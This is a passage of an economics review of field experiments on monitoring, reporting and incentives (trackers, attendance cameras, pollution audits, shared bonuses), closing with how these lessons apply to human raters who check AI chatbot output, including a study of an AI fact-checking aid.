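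Where managers accepted de Rochambeau's offer of a tracker and it was installed, trucks went an estimated 58% faster on average, partly because drivers took shorter breaks. Accidents and maintenance costs did not rise. Since 65% of the offers led to an installation, the average increase across all trucks offered a tracker was roughly 38%.

The speeds come from interviews with managers and drivers, because trucks without trackers had no GPS data to compare. De Rochambeau got similar results from both sets of interviews. But a driver who knows that the manager can see the truck has a reason to remember his breaks as short, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

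In the signal model, an overseer has no obvious reason to refuse a free and accurate report, because they can ignore it if it isn't useful. De Rochambeau's explanation is that some drivers work hard partly because they want the manager to think well of them. Arriving promptly shows that a driver is conscientious when there is no tracker, but with one it might show only that he knew the manager was watching. He then has less reason to make an effort, especially over things the tracker can't detect. The manager can't fix this by ignoring the data, because the driver still knows the tracker is there.

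The managers' choices fit this explanation. They tended to install trackers on the trucks of drivers who had been slower, had more accidents and broken more rules, such as the rule against carrying unauthorised passengers. The trackers also increased speed most among drivers who had performed badly before. Good drivers sped up little or not at all, and they became less likely to follow the company's rules and take good care of the truck. They also reported lower job satisfaction and a worse relationship with the manager.

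Some managers may have had less admirable motives. The drivers they chose to track typically came from a different county than the manager, and in Liberia people from the same county often have relatives or friends in common. Managers may have been reluctant to monitor people with whom they had such ties. The evidence that tracking harmed good drivers makes the refusals look more sensible, but it probably comes from only a few trucks, since managers mostly kept trackers away from those drivers.

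The Kenyan experiment can't show how often owners would refuse a tracker, because everyone in it had signed up for one. The two groups of drivers may also have differed in how much they were trusted at the start. A Liberian driver whose manager already trusted him could lose some of that trust, whereas many Nairobi owners seem to have had little trust in their drivers to begin with.

This type of refusal makes sense only when the monitored party cares what the overseer thinks. That is plausible for an employee who checks an AI system's output, but much less so for the system itself.

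### Bonuses and extra visits in a Chinese car factory

The experiments with trackers didn't compare better records with higher pay for the same kind of work. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) came closer by randomising both bonuses and monitoring among new recruits at a Chinese electric car factory, where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days.

Some applicants' job offers included a signing bonus of 1,600 yuan, payable after a month if they were still there. The bonus raised their total pay over three months by about 16%. Some of the workers hired without this offer got the same amount as a surprise after a month. The researchers could therefore separate the bonus's effect on who took the job from its effect on how people worked.

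The signing bonus raised the share of applicants who accepted the job by 10.6 percentage points, from 68%. Both bonuses led people to work longer hours and made them less likely to quit, but neither significantly improved their performance ratings.

For the monitoring experiment, the researchers randomised 79 workstations, some of which received one extra visit a week from an independent monitor. Workers at those stations got higher scores from team managers and more performance bonuses from plant supervisors, but they did not work longer hours and were more likely to quit. Workers who got both the bonus and the extra visits seem to have experienced both effects, with the bonus offsetting part of the rise in quitting.

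The bonuses were worth more to the firm than they cost, but the extra monitoring produced a net loss, mainly because the firm had to recruit and train replacements for workers who left. The result might be different in a firm that can replace people cheaply, or one where a single faulty part does serious damage.

Monitors in this factory did much more than inform a manager. According to *Money or Monitoring*, a monitor stands close by for about five minutes, watches people work and either corrects problems on the spot or reports them to the team manager. Serious breaches go on record and can lead to a deduction from pay. The better scores could therefore have come from advice or fear of a deduction as much as from better information. The extra quitting could have come from the discomfort of being watched at close range, and a tracker under a dashboard causes less of that discomfort.

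The bonuses didn't reward good work either. The signing bonus depended only on staying for a month, and the surprise bonus didn't depend on anything the worker knew about in advance. So it isn't very surprising that the bonuses affected hours and quitting more than quality. The experiment is better evidence about whether to pay people more or supervise them more closely than about whether to pay for a measured result.

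The stations already received about 11 visits a week, so one more was a small change. The extra visit may have felt like a larger change because it was more formal, but it seems a little odd that such a small increase drove out enough people to outweigh the benefits. Another factory should test the extra visit on a small scale before relying on either result.

### Checks with small and large penalties

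A smaller experiment in Germany gives more reason to doubt that checking people's work is enough. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins. The students took the coins home in four boxes and agreed on an exact time to return them the next day. Full pay was €20.

One group knew that nobody would check their work. A second knew that the researchers would check one box and deduct €1 if it contained more than ten mistakes. A third would also have one box checked, but would lose €15 if it contained more than two mistakes.

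| Condition | Average number of mistakes | Increase in the chance of returning late (percentage points) | Students who stole coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.2 | – | 3 of 30 |
| Check, €1 penalty | 10.0 | 35 | 3 of 30 |
| Check, €15 penalty | 6.9 | 36 | 3 of 31 |

Checking work with a €1 penalty did not improve accuracy. Belot and Schröder report that the €15 penalty cut mistakes by 40%, though the averages in the table differ by only a third. The evidence for this improvement is also weaker than their analysis suggests, because their regression assumes that the number of mistakes varied much less between students than it did. Going by the averages and the spread within each group, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly a third of the time.

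The increase in lateness is better supported. It was about the same under both penalties, and students facing the €1 penalty had spent no more time on the task, so extra care over the coins doesn't explain it. Belot and Schröder conclude that the students were retaliating against a sign of distrust in the way that had the mildest consequences for them. They faced no penalty for turning up late, whereas careless work could cost them money and theft is a crime.

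Students in both groups with checks had to come back another day for the rest of their pay. A more mundane explanation may be that some resented this second trip more than the distrust. The abstract of the journal version, also called *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, keeps the interpretation that workers were retaliating.

The risk of losing a job may explain why the Nairobi result differs from the result with the €1 penalty. Owners in Nairobi got longer hours and lower repair bills without any new payment or fine, but a driver there needs the owner to hire him again the next morning, and the job is worth an estimated US$442 to him. Owners and drivers stopped working together only 26 times during the study, so the possibility of losing the job may have been enough. A student who sorts coins once has no such job to protect and stands to lose only €1. Neither experiment varied how long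 the working relationship would last, so this explanation remains untested.

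## Attendance records with and without consequences in public services

Public employers often have less power over their staff than a Nairobi minibus owner, who can replace a driver the next morning. A national survey in India found 24% of teachers absent during school hours, and in many countries teachers have enough political power to resist stricter attendance rules. Officials who receive better attendance records may therefore be unable or unwilling to act on them.

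### Cameras and daily pay for teachers

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied an employer that could act on attendance records. Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation, runs informal schools in villages around Udaipur in Rajasthan. Each school has about 20 pupils and only one teacher, so it closes when the teacher is absent. In August 2003 the teacher absence rate was 44%, even though Seva Mandir scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them.

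The next month, Seva Mandir gave cameras with a tamper-proof date and time function to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as valid if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten valid days, plus 50 rupees for each additional valid day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees (about US$23) a month. Seva Mandir reminded them, as usual, that they could be dismissed for repeated absence, but it dismissed nobody during the study.

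Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the comparison schools. Almost a quarter of the comparison teachers were absent on more than half of the visits, but no teacher with a camera was. After four years the gap had narrowed, with absence at 28% in the camera schools and 39% in the others.

The pupils also learned more. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, and 26% of them went on to government schools, compared with 16% in the comparison group. The visitors found teachers in both groups equally likely to be teaching when the school was open, so there was no sign that teachers paid to turn up did less once there. Pupils came no more regularly on days when school was open, but they got about 30% more days of teaching because it was open more often.

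The photographs were a fairly accurate record. On 1,337 days with both photographs and an unannounced visit, the two agreed 80% of the time. In another 13% of cases the school was open but the day didn't count, often because the photographs were less than five hours apart. In only 4% of cases, the teacher was missing in the middle of the day but had valid photographs from the start and end of the day.

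Average pay was about 1,000 rupees a month in both groups, so the new pay rule added little to the wage bill, though Seva Mandir also had to pay for cameras, film and checking. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a bonus of 75 rupees a day, starting only after 21 days, would have produced the same attendance for 22% less.

### Separating the pay from the watching

Unlike the other teachers, those with cameras had their attendance recorded daily for Seva Mandir and were paid according to it. Duflo and colleagues could not feasibly give some teachers cameras without the new pay rule, so they relied on how the financial reward for attending changed during the month while the camera recorded every day.

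Suppose a teacher has been ill and has worked only five days, with five working days left. Even perfect attendance would bring her only to ten days, so she will earn 500 rupees whatever she does. The camera still records her absences, but she has no financial reason to come. On the first day of the next month the count starts again, and attending can again help her earn the bonus. A teacher who has already passed ten days earns 50 rupees for each further day she works, so the new month gives her no additional reason to attend.

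In the attendance data, teachers who had fallen short of the bonus became more likely to work when a new month began, while those who had already qualified did not. This is good evidence that pay affected attendance, but it doesn't show how much of the overall improvement came from pay.

For that, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a teacher's decision each morning. On the last day of the month, a teacher who has worked d days so far goes to school if

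β[π(d + 1) − π(d)] > μ − P + ε.

π(d) is the month's pay after d days of attendance, and β converts rupees into the same units as the other terms. μ is the value of a day off minus any satisfaction from teaching, P is the unpleasantness of a possible scolding for being absent, and ε covers chance events such as illness. The bracket is zero for a teacher with fewer than ten days of attendance and 50 rupees for one with ten or more. Earlier in the month, the teacher also considers how much attending today would improve her chance of earning bonuses later.

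If the cameras had an effect of their own, P would be larger, because Seva Mandir would notice more absences. The researchers estimated the model using only teachers with cameras, then calculated how often those teachers would work without the bonus. One of their preferred versions gave 12.9 days a month, exactly the average in the comparison schools. With the bonus, the teachers actually worked about 17. On this estimate, the bonus explains the entire difference, and the cameras had no effect of their own.

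That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The teachers must not have feared dismissal, which is plausible given that Seva Mandir kept even those who missed almost an entire month. They must also have minded a scolding about equally for each missed day, and nothing else that affects attendance can have changed at the start of the month. If Seva Mandir had judged teachers by their monthly totals, for example, fear of its disapproval could have produced the same pattern as the bonus. Its head of education said that it judged them over a year or more.

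The choice of model also matters. The simplest version predicted that teachers without a bonus would work an absurd 1.3 days a month. Only versions that allowed for differences between teachers and for absences lasting several days came close to the comparison group. But the researchers used this same comparison both to test the model and to show that the cameras had no separate effect. If the cameras alone had added two days of work, a correct model would have predicted about 15 days for the comparison group and would have seemed wrong.

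A later change in the pay rule allowed a more independent test of the models. The preferred models predicted that teachers would work between 17.8 and 20.2 days under the new rule, and they actually worked 17.4. The models predicted the direction of the change correctly but may somewhat overstate the response to pay, in which case being watched could also have had some effect. The abstract of the journal version, *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012), says that teachers responded strongly to pay but no longer says that pay alone can explain the difference.

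Even if the estimate is right, cameras without bonuses might have had some effect. An organisation that already docks pay for absences has less reason to scold teachers for them. Without the bonus, Seva Mandir might have used the photographs to scold more teachers or to dismiss those who were absent most often.

### Nurses with excuses

Seva Mandir tried a similar system with government nurses in the same district, but this time it could only report their attendance (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008, *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*). An earlier survey had found the small rural health centres closed 56% of the time. Nurses had to sign a register three times a day and stamp it with the date and time, using a password-protected machine. Seva Mandir collected the registers each month and sent a summary of absences to the health administration, which was responsible for paying and disciplining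 the nurses.

The penalties looked severe. A nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. In centres with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored attendance only on Mondays, when the district had told all nurses to be at their posts.

From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found 59% of monitored nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. This Monday gap is imprecise, partly because the researchers didn't visit the comparison centres until September. The gap across all days was about 24 percentage points and better supported. From November to the following June, Monday attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, it had fallen to about 25% among monitored nurses, compared with roughly 35% among unmonitored nurses. In centres with two nurses, the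 effect on the monitored nurse lasted longer but also disappeared by the end.

The official records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly at a meeting or working in the villages, and more "machine problems", but no matching rise in absence. An exempt day counted as attendance. A nurse who came on one of four monitored Mondays would have an absence rate of 75% and lose three days' pay. If her supervisor accepted that she had been doing survey work on two of the three Mondays she missed, her absence rate would be 25% and she would lose nothing.

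Broken machines had a similar effect. A nurse whose machine broke didn't have to stamp until someone repaired or replaced it, and the repairer first had to find her at the centre. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. Seva Mandir later required nurses to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days. The camera scheme had also credited teachers for days when their equipment failed, but Seva Mandir ran those schools itself and could send a replacement.

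Fixing the exemptions was harder because it needed the cooperation of the nurses' supervisors. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not increased. The additional exemptions were mostly for surveys and immunisation work in the villages, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone. Local health officials refused to share their own lists of exempt days. They were either granting false exemptions or accepting ones the nurses had made up.

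The chief medical officer could see the number of exempt days rising in the data and graphs that Seva Mandir sent him. But the head of the district had proposed penalising nurses, while the health officials had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to come to work only half the time. Allowing more exemptions let the officials follow the rules on paper and avoid a confrontation.

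Patients put little pressure on the nurses either. An open centre had fewer than one patient at a time on average, and patient attendance didn't rise when the nurses were coming to work. Most people in the area had already turned to private practitioners and traditional healers, although these cost more.

In the signal model, the officials who decided on penalties had a low V, which more accurate time stamps could not change. The penalty also made the record less accurate, because it gave nurses a reason to break machines and collect exemptions. Seva Mandir kept paying for a monitoring system that no longer affected attendance.

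J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research centre where the three economists worked, concludes that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. This is probably too general, because Seva Mandir also had discretion in its own schools and kept the camera scheme going for years. The outcome seems to depend on whether the people with discretion want the scheme to work. Teachers and nurses also differed in other ways, such as their job security and how their penalties worked, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of enforcement. The nurses' records are stronger evidence, because their attendance fell while exemptions multiplied and penalties became rare.

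### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

Formal penalties aren't always necessary, at least for a short period. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana set out to give 5.7 million farmers cheques worth about US$0.9 billion in total before the monsoon, so that they could buy seed and fertiliser. Local agricultural officers organised a meeting in each village to hand out the cheques. Farmers who missed the meeting had to get signatures from two officials and collect their cheques from an office.

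In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the state government to tell 122 of the 498 officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would ask whether and when the cheques had arrived and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their superiors would then see a report rating each area from "Poor" to "Excellent". The state's commissioner of agriculture explained this to the officers by video.

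The researchers measured the results from bank records rather than from the calls. In the other officers' areas, 69% of farmers had cashed their cheques by the time the monsoon arrived, and 83% eventually did. The announcement raised the first share by 2.4 percentage points and the second by 1.3. The second increase reduced the number of farmers who never received their money by 7.8%, or about 17,800 people. Farmers without a listed phone number seem to have benefited as much as those the call centre could reach.

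The calls cost about US$36,000 and led to roughly US$1 million in additional payments. That is 3.6 cents per extra dollar delivered, or about US$2 per additional farmer paid. The cost was under one cent per dollar for money that arrived before the monsoon. These figures leave out the time that officials and researchers spent on planning. They also leave out the officers' additional effort, which Muralidharan and colleagues put at only about US$9,000.

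An extra dollar delivered to a farmer is a transfer from the government, so the researchers counted as a benefit to society only the advantage of farmers having the money when they needed it. They assumed that farmers borrow at 25% a year and that the government earns 5% on its deposits. This benefit came to about US$140,000, roughly four times the cost.

Officers faced no fine or bonus, but they could expect their superiors to see how they compared with colleagues, and perhaps to admonish them for a poor rating or remember a good one when deciding on future rewards. The reports came out in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. Superiors therefore couldn't have used the reports to improve the work as it happened, and the officers were responding to the prospect of being reported on.

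Muralidharan and colleagues think the effect could be larger where reports arrive in time to be useful. A preliminary result in *Motivating and monitoring public service provision* (Marchenko and Bridle, 2020) is consistent with this. An app that shows Indian officials where wage payments for public works are stuck cut processing times by 24% in areas with especially long delays.

However, the cheques went out over a few weeks, so officers had little time to learn whether a bad rating would have consequences for them. The nurses in Rajasthan also responded at first, but the effect lasted about six months. If the Telangana officers' superiors had ignored the ratings season after season, the officers might have stopped worrying about them. The government had strong reasons to care in 2018, with an election approaching and the press watching. Muralidharan and colleagues expect such monitoring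 to work only where there is political interest in better services.

The ratings were also too imprecise to justify severe consequences. Farmers' phone answers matched the bank records 89% of the time, but the two sources disagreed 31% of the time about which of two officers had done better. Most of this disagreement came from calling too few farmers per area. The researchers consider the data good enough for deciding which officers to push harder, but perhaps not for suspensions or promotions.

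### Sharing a bonus in Sierra Leone

If an overseer gains nothing from good work, an obvious remedy is to pay them for it. *Financial Incentives in Multi-layered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 372 public health units in Sierra Leone. A typical unit has one supervisor and eight part-time health workers, who visit households in their villages, especially households with pregnant women or new mothers.

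The researchers offered 2,000 leones (about 23 US cents) for each visit a worker reported. In some units the worker got all of it, in others the supervisor did, and in others the two split it equally. A control group had no bonus. The researchers measured the results by asking a random sample of households how many visits they had received. The table also includes early figures from the workers' own reports, which Marchenko and Bridle published before the household survey was complete.

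| Who received the bonus | Increase in visits, according to households | Visits per 2,000 leones spent | Services per month, according to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 4 |
| Worker only | about 40% | 6.5 | 15 |
| Supervisor only | about 40% | 9.6 | 8 |
| Half each | 63% | 16.1 | 10 |

The increase in visits was 61% larger when the bonus was shared than when only one side received it. Deserranno and colleagues also give averages of 5.3 visits per household without a bonus, 7.1 with a one-sided bonus and 8.7 with a shared one. The 7.1 doesn't quite match the 40% increase for one-sided bonuses. It would be an increase of 34%, which would make the advantage of sharing even larger. Visits did not get shorter, and women in the units with shared bonuses were more likely to give birth in a health facility.

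If the government had relied on the workers' own figures, it would have chosen a different scheme, paying the worker alone. Marchenko and Bridle warned that workers might be inflating their numbers, but the later checks found little exaggeration. Workers had left many visits unreported, and they reported more completely when they received a larger share of the bonus. Much of the apparent advantage of paying workers probably came from better reporting, although the early figures also covered services other than visits and so aren't fully comparable with the household survey.

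Under-reporting also made the bonuses look cheap. The programme paid 2,000 leones per reported visit, so it could get 16.1 visits for that amount only if most visits went unreported. If a government made reporting easier, it would have to pay for more of the visits, and the cost per visit would rise.

Sharing the bonus between supervisors and workers worked well because each side's effort made the other's more useful. Supervisors trained and advised the workers and helped them gain their villages' trust, which was more useful when the workers were keen to make visits. Supervisors put in as much additional effort for half the bonus as for all of it, apparently because the workers they were helping were now motivated too.

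Supervisors who received the whole bonus could in principle have achieved the same result by sharing it with workers, but on average they gave workers less than a tenth of it, and workers almost never paid supervisors. Deserranno and colleagues estimate that the best division would give the worker 54%, though they expect this to vary with how much workers and supervisors depend on each other.

The experiment by Deserranno and colleagues is good evidence for paying overseers who help people do their jobs. It is weaker evidence for paying them to catch misconduct, because monitoring was only a small part of these supervisors' work. The experiment also relied on extensive checks of the workers' reports, without which a worker and a supervisor could have invented visits and split the money. The health officials in Rajasthan would have had a similar opportunity if they had earned a bonus for every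 day a nurse was recorded as present. The easiest way to earn it would have been to grant another exemption, so the bonus would have had to depend on unannounced visits by someone else.

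## Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat

In Rajasthan, the officials who could excuse a nurse's absence gained nothing from an accurate record. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in a worse position, because they could lose business by reporting accurately.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories that could pollute heavily, because official inspections seemed to be failing. The overseer is the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants, and the reporter is the auditor. An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the board. Under the court's scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

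The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off an auditor for a false report. But an auditor known to be lenient could still expect more work, and one who skipped the measurements could charge less. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and plants as saying that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about US$200). Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. According to a report to the experiment's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), many of the auditors with the best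 reputations had cut back or given up auditing because they couldn't do it accurately at a profit.

The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never acted on them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to use the reports.

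### Readings just below the limit

To find out how accurate the reports were, the researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They called these repeat measurements backchecks.

Auditors under the usual system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys. They placed 73% of plants in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

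The backchecks didn't show this clustering, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. Plants knew the audit date in advance and may have run their filters harder that day, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. That might explain some low audit readings, but it doesn't easily explain why so many were just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings were within the limit, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. If they seldom reported a legal reading as over the limit, about a third of the readings they reported as legal were actually over it, so the board learned little from a favourable report.

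### The four parts of the reform

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. It could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
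- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from the study's funds. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a modest profit.
- **Backchecks.** The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy.
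- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so this part added nothing to the audit fees.

The researchers scored accuracy by averaging the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck across pollutants. Emissions vary from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ from one taken ten days later. Averaging cancels many of these chance differences, while an auditor who consistently reports too little still gets a bad score.

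Each part would probably have been weak by itself. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor randomly assigned to a plant but paid 24,000 rupees might not be able to afford the laboratory tests.

### More accurate reports and lower emissions

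At the end of the second year, the researchers backchecked plants in both groups and compared 1,118 pairs of readings.

| Measure | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, all pollutants (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |
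| Average under-reporting, all pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of readings reported as legal that were actually over the limit fell from a third to about one in twelve. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

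In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The estimate is less certain when the researchers also subtract the backcheck readings (p = 0.12), but it is in the same direction.

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 of the plants. They based their main estimate on 1,439 readings from plants outside a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.4. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to detect. A few very dirty plants in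 the comparison group raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to about 60%, which could easily be chance. The drop in emissions seems to have come from roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants, many of which could cut their emissions a lot and still be over the limit.

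The board's penalties probably explain this, because a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases. For plants above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

However, these figures describe how the board responded to its own inspections, not to audits. The plants may have expected it to treat accurate audits the same way, especially after the court's order in 2010, but the experiment didn't measure this. Auditors also advise plants on controlling pollution, so properly conducted audits may have reduced pollution by producing better advice. The effect was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which fits fear of penalties better but doesn't rule out the role of advice.

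The reform improved the audit reports but left the penalties for pollution unchanged, so for the board it was an information treatment. But the reports improved only because the researchers had changed what the auditors stood to gain. An incentive for the reporter can therefore make information useful to the overseer, provided it rewards accuracy. The airtime for Mozambican teachers rewarded them only for completing the attendance cards. A penalty for the monitored party can make the record worse, as it did when Rajasthan's nurses began collecting exemptions.

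### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment can't show, for example, whether random assignment would have been enough without the backchecks, or whether the higher fee was necessary.

The accuracy pay began a year later than the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Under the reformed system, the pollution levels in auditors' reports fell during 2009, probably because plants were getting cleaner. At the start of 2010 they jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, whose reports stayed roughly flat, and then began to fall again. The jump coincided with the new pay rule, which is reasonable evidence that the money made auditors more truthful.

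The jump in reported pollution under the pay formula is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because other things changed at the same time. The researchers explained the formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors may also have learned how inaccurate they had been. The board received a summary of auditors' accuracy at the end of that year, which may have made some of them worry about their certificates. The researchers also drew auditors afresh, and the number of firms working under the reformed system rose from 18 to 27. The jump is in reported pollution rather than accuracy because the comparison plants had no backchecks until late 2010.

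The timing also can't show what accuracy pay would do by itself, because auditors received it only after the other three changes were in place. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a bonus of a few thousand rupees might not have made up for losing a client.

Tentative evidence suggests that the backchecks improved accuracy even without the pay incentive. When the researchers began checking comparison plants, audit firms that had recently been checked at one became more accurate at other plants under the usual system, where pay did not depend on accuracy. The firms had apparently realised that somebody might check their work there too.

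### Sending more inspectors

The board could also have inspected more plants itself instead of relying on auditors. In the separate experiment, pairs of recently retired board staff made extra visits to 481 plants chosen at random, while another 480 received the usual number. According to preliminary results in the 2013 report to the funder, plants averaged 3.1 inspections a year with the extra visits and 1.4 without them.

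The inspectors found more violations. During the experiment, the board issued 0.35 citations per plant in the group with extra inspections, compared with 0.15 in the other group, and nearly twice as many warnings of closure. But it was not detectably more likely to close a plant or cut off its electricity. Pollution was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the group with extra inspections, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

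That is about half the estimated effect of the audit reform, but both estimates are too uncertain to show which approach reduced pollution more.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the weak result mainly to poor targeting. The heavy penalties went to extreme polluters, but the extra visits went to randomly chosen plants, most of which were not extreme polluters. The paper estimates that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. Supervisors in Paraguay had a similar advantage when they chose which agents should get a tracking phone. The project's summary, republished on Grantome, describes the gains from extra inspections as costly because the board has to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

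The board's choices were better than random even though its information about pollution was poor. More accurate audits might therefore also make inspections more useful by showing the board where to send its inspectors, but neither experiment tested this.

### Costs and the risk of collusion

Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost about US$400 more per plant per year than usual audits, and that the backchecks cost another US$180. Adding what plants spent on equipment to reduce pollution brings the total to around US$1,300 per plant, compared with benefits of about US$7,300. The benefits are much less certain than the costs of auditing, because the researchers had no good estimates of the harm these pollutants do in Gujarat and instead used the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters.

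Duflo and colleagues advise against trying to save money by checking very few readings and punishing false ones severely, because of the risk of bribery. With fewer checks, an auditor has fewer people to bribe, and each favourable result is worth more. They warn that even with checks on 20% of readings, the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years.

Another way to test a reporter is to create a situation where the tester already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds US$20 to a till and sees whether the cashier reports the surplus. Doing the same in Gujarat would mean asking plants to pollute more, so Duflo and colleagues consider backchecks the next best option. This kind of test is easier to set up when the planted error does no harm.

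### What India adopted

According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. These changes do not include pay for accuracy, although the jump in reported pollution at the start of 2010 suggests that such pay made auditors more truthful. Without it, the scheme depends more on auditors believing that they could lose their certificate after a bad recheck.

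India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random. They bar auditors from projects where they have family, financial or earlier consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, a commentary, argues that India still needs a central pool of fees and repeat audits. The Gujarat results give this some support, since random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor but not from offering the assigned one extra money for a favourable report. The same weakness could affect audits of AI developers if the developer pays the auditor directly.

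## Evidence and bonuses for people who check AI output

Gujarat's auditors became more truthful when their pay depended on repeat measurements of what they reported. AI companies pay people known as raters to judge accuracy, for instance to decide whether a chatbot's statements are true. Raters oversee the AI system. A company can give them better information about each statement or pay them more for judging correctly.

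In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested evidence and bonuses on the same task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had independently judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer when scoring everyone else.

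The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They had passed a general competence filter but had no special skill in checking facts. The researchers paid them by the hour and told them to check a few sentences carefully rather than rush through many.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

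This AI checker matched the known answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters did better. Letting a majority of raters decide these 280 sentences and the AI checker decide the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers concentrated on helping raters with the low-confidence sentences, where they were most useful.

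### Quotations and verdicts

One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI checker's output. The least directive version showed only its web searches and their results. Another added verbatim quotations it had selected from the websites. Fuller versions added various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence score. In a "debate" version, raters saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Each group had about 72 people, who saw on-screen warnings that the AI checker could be wrong.

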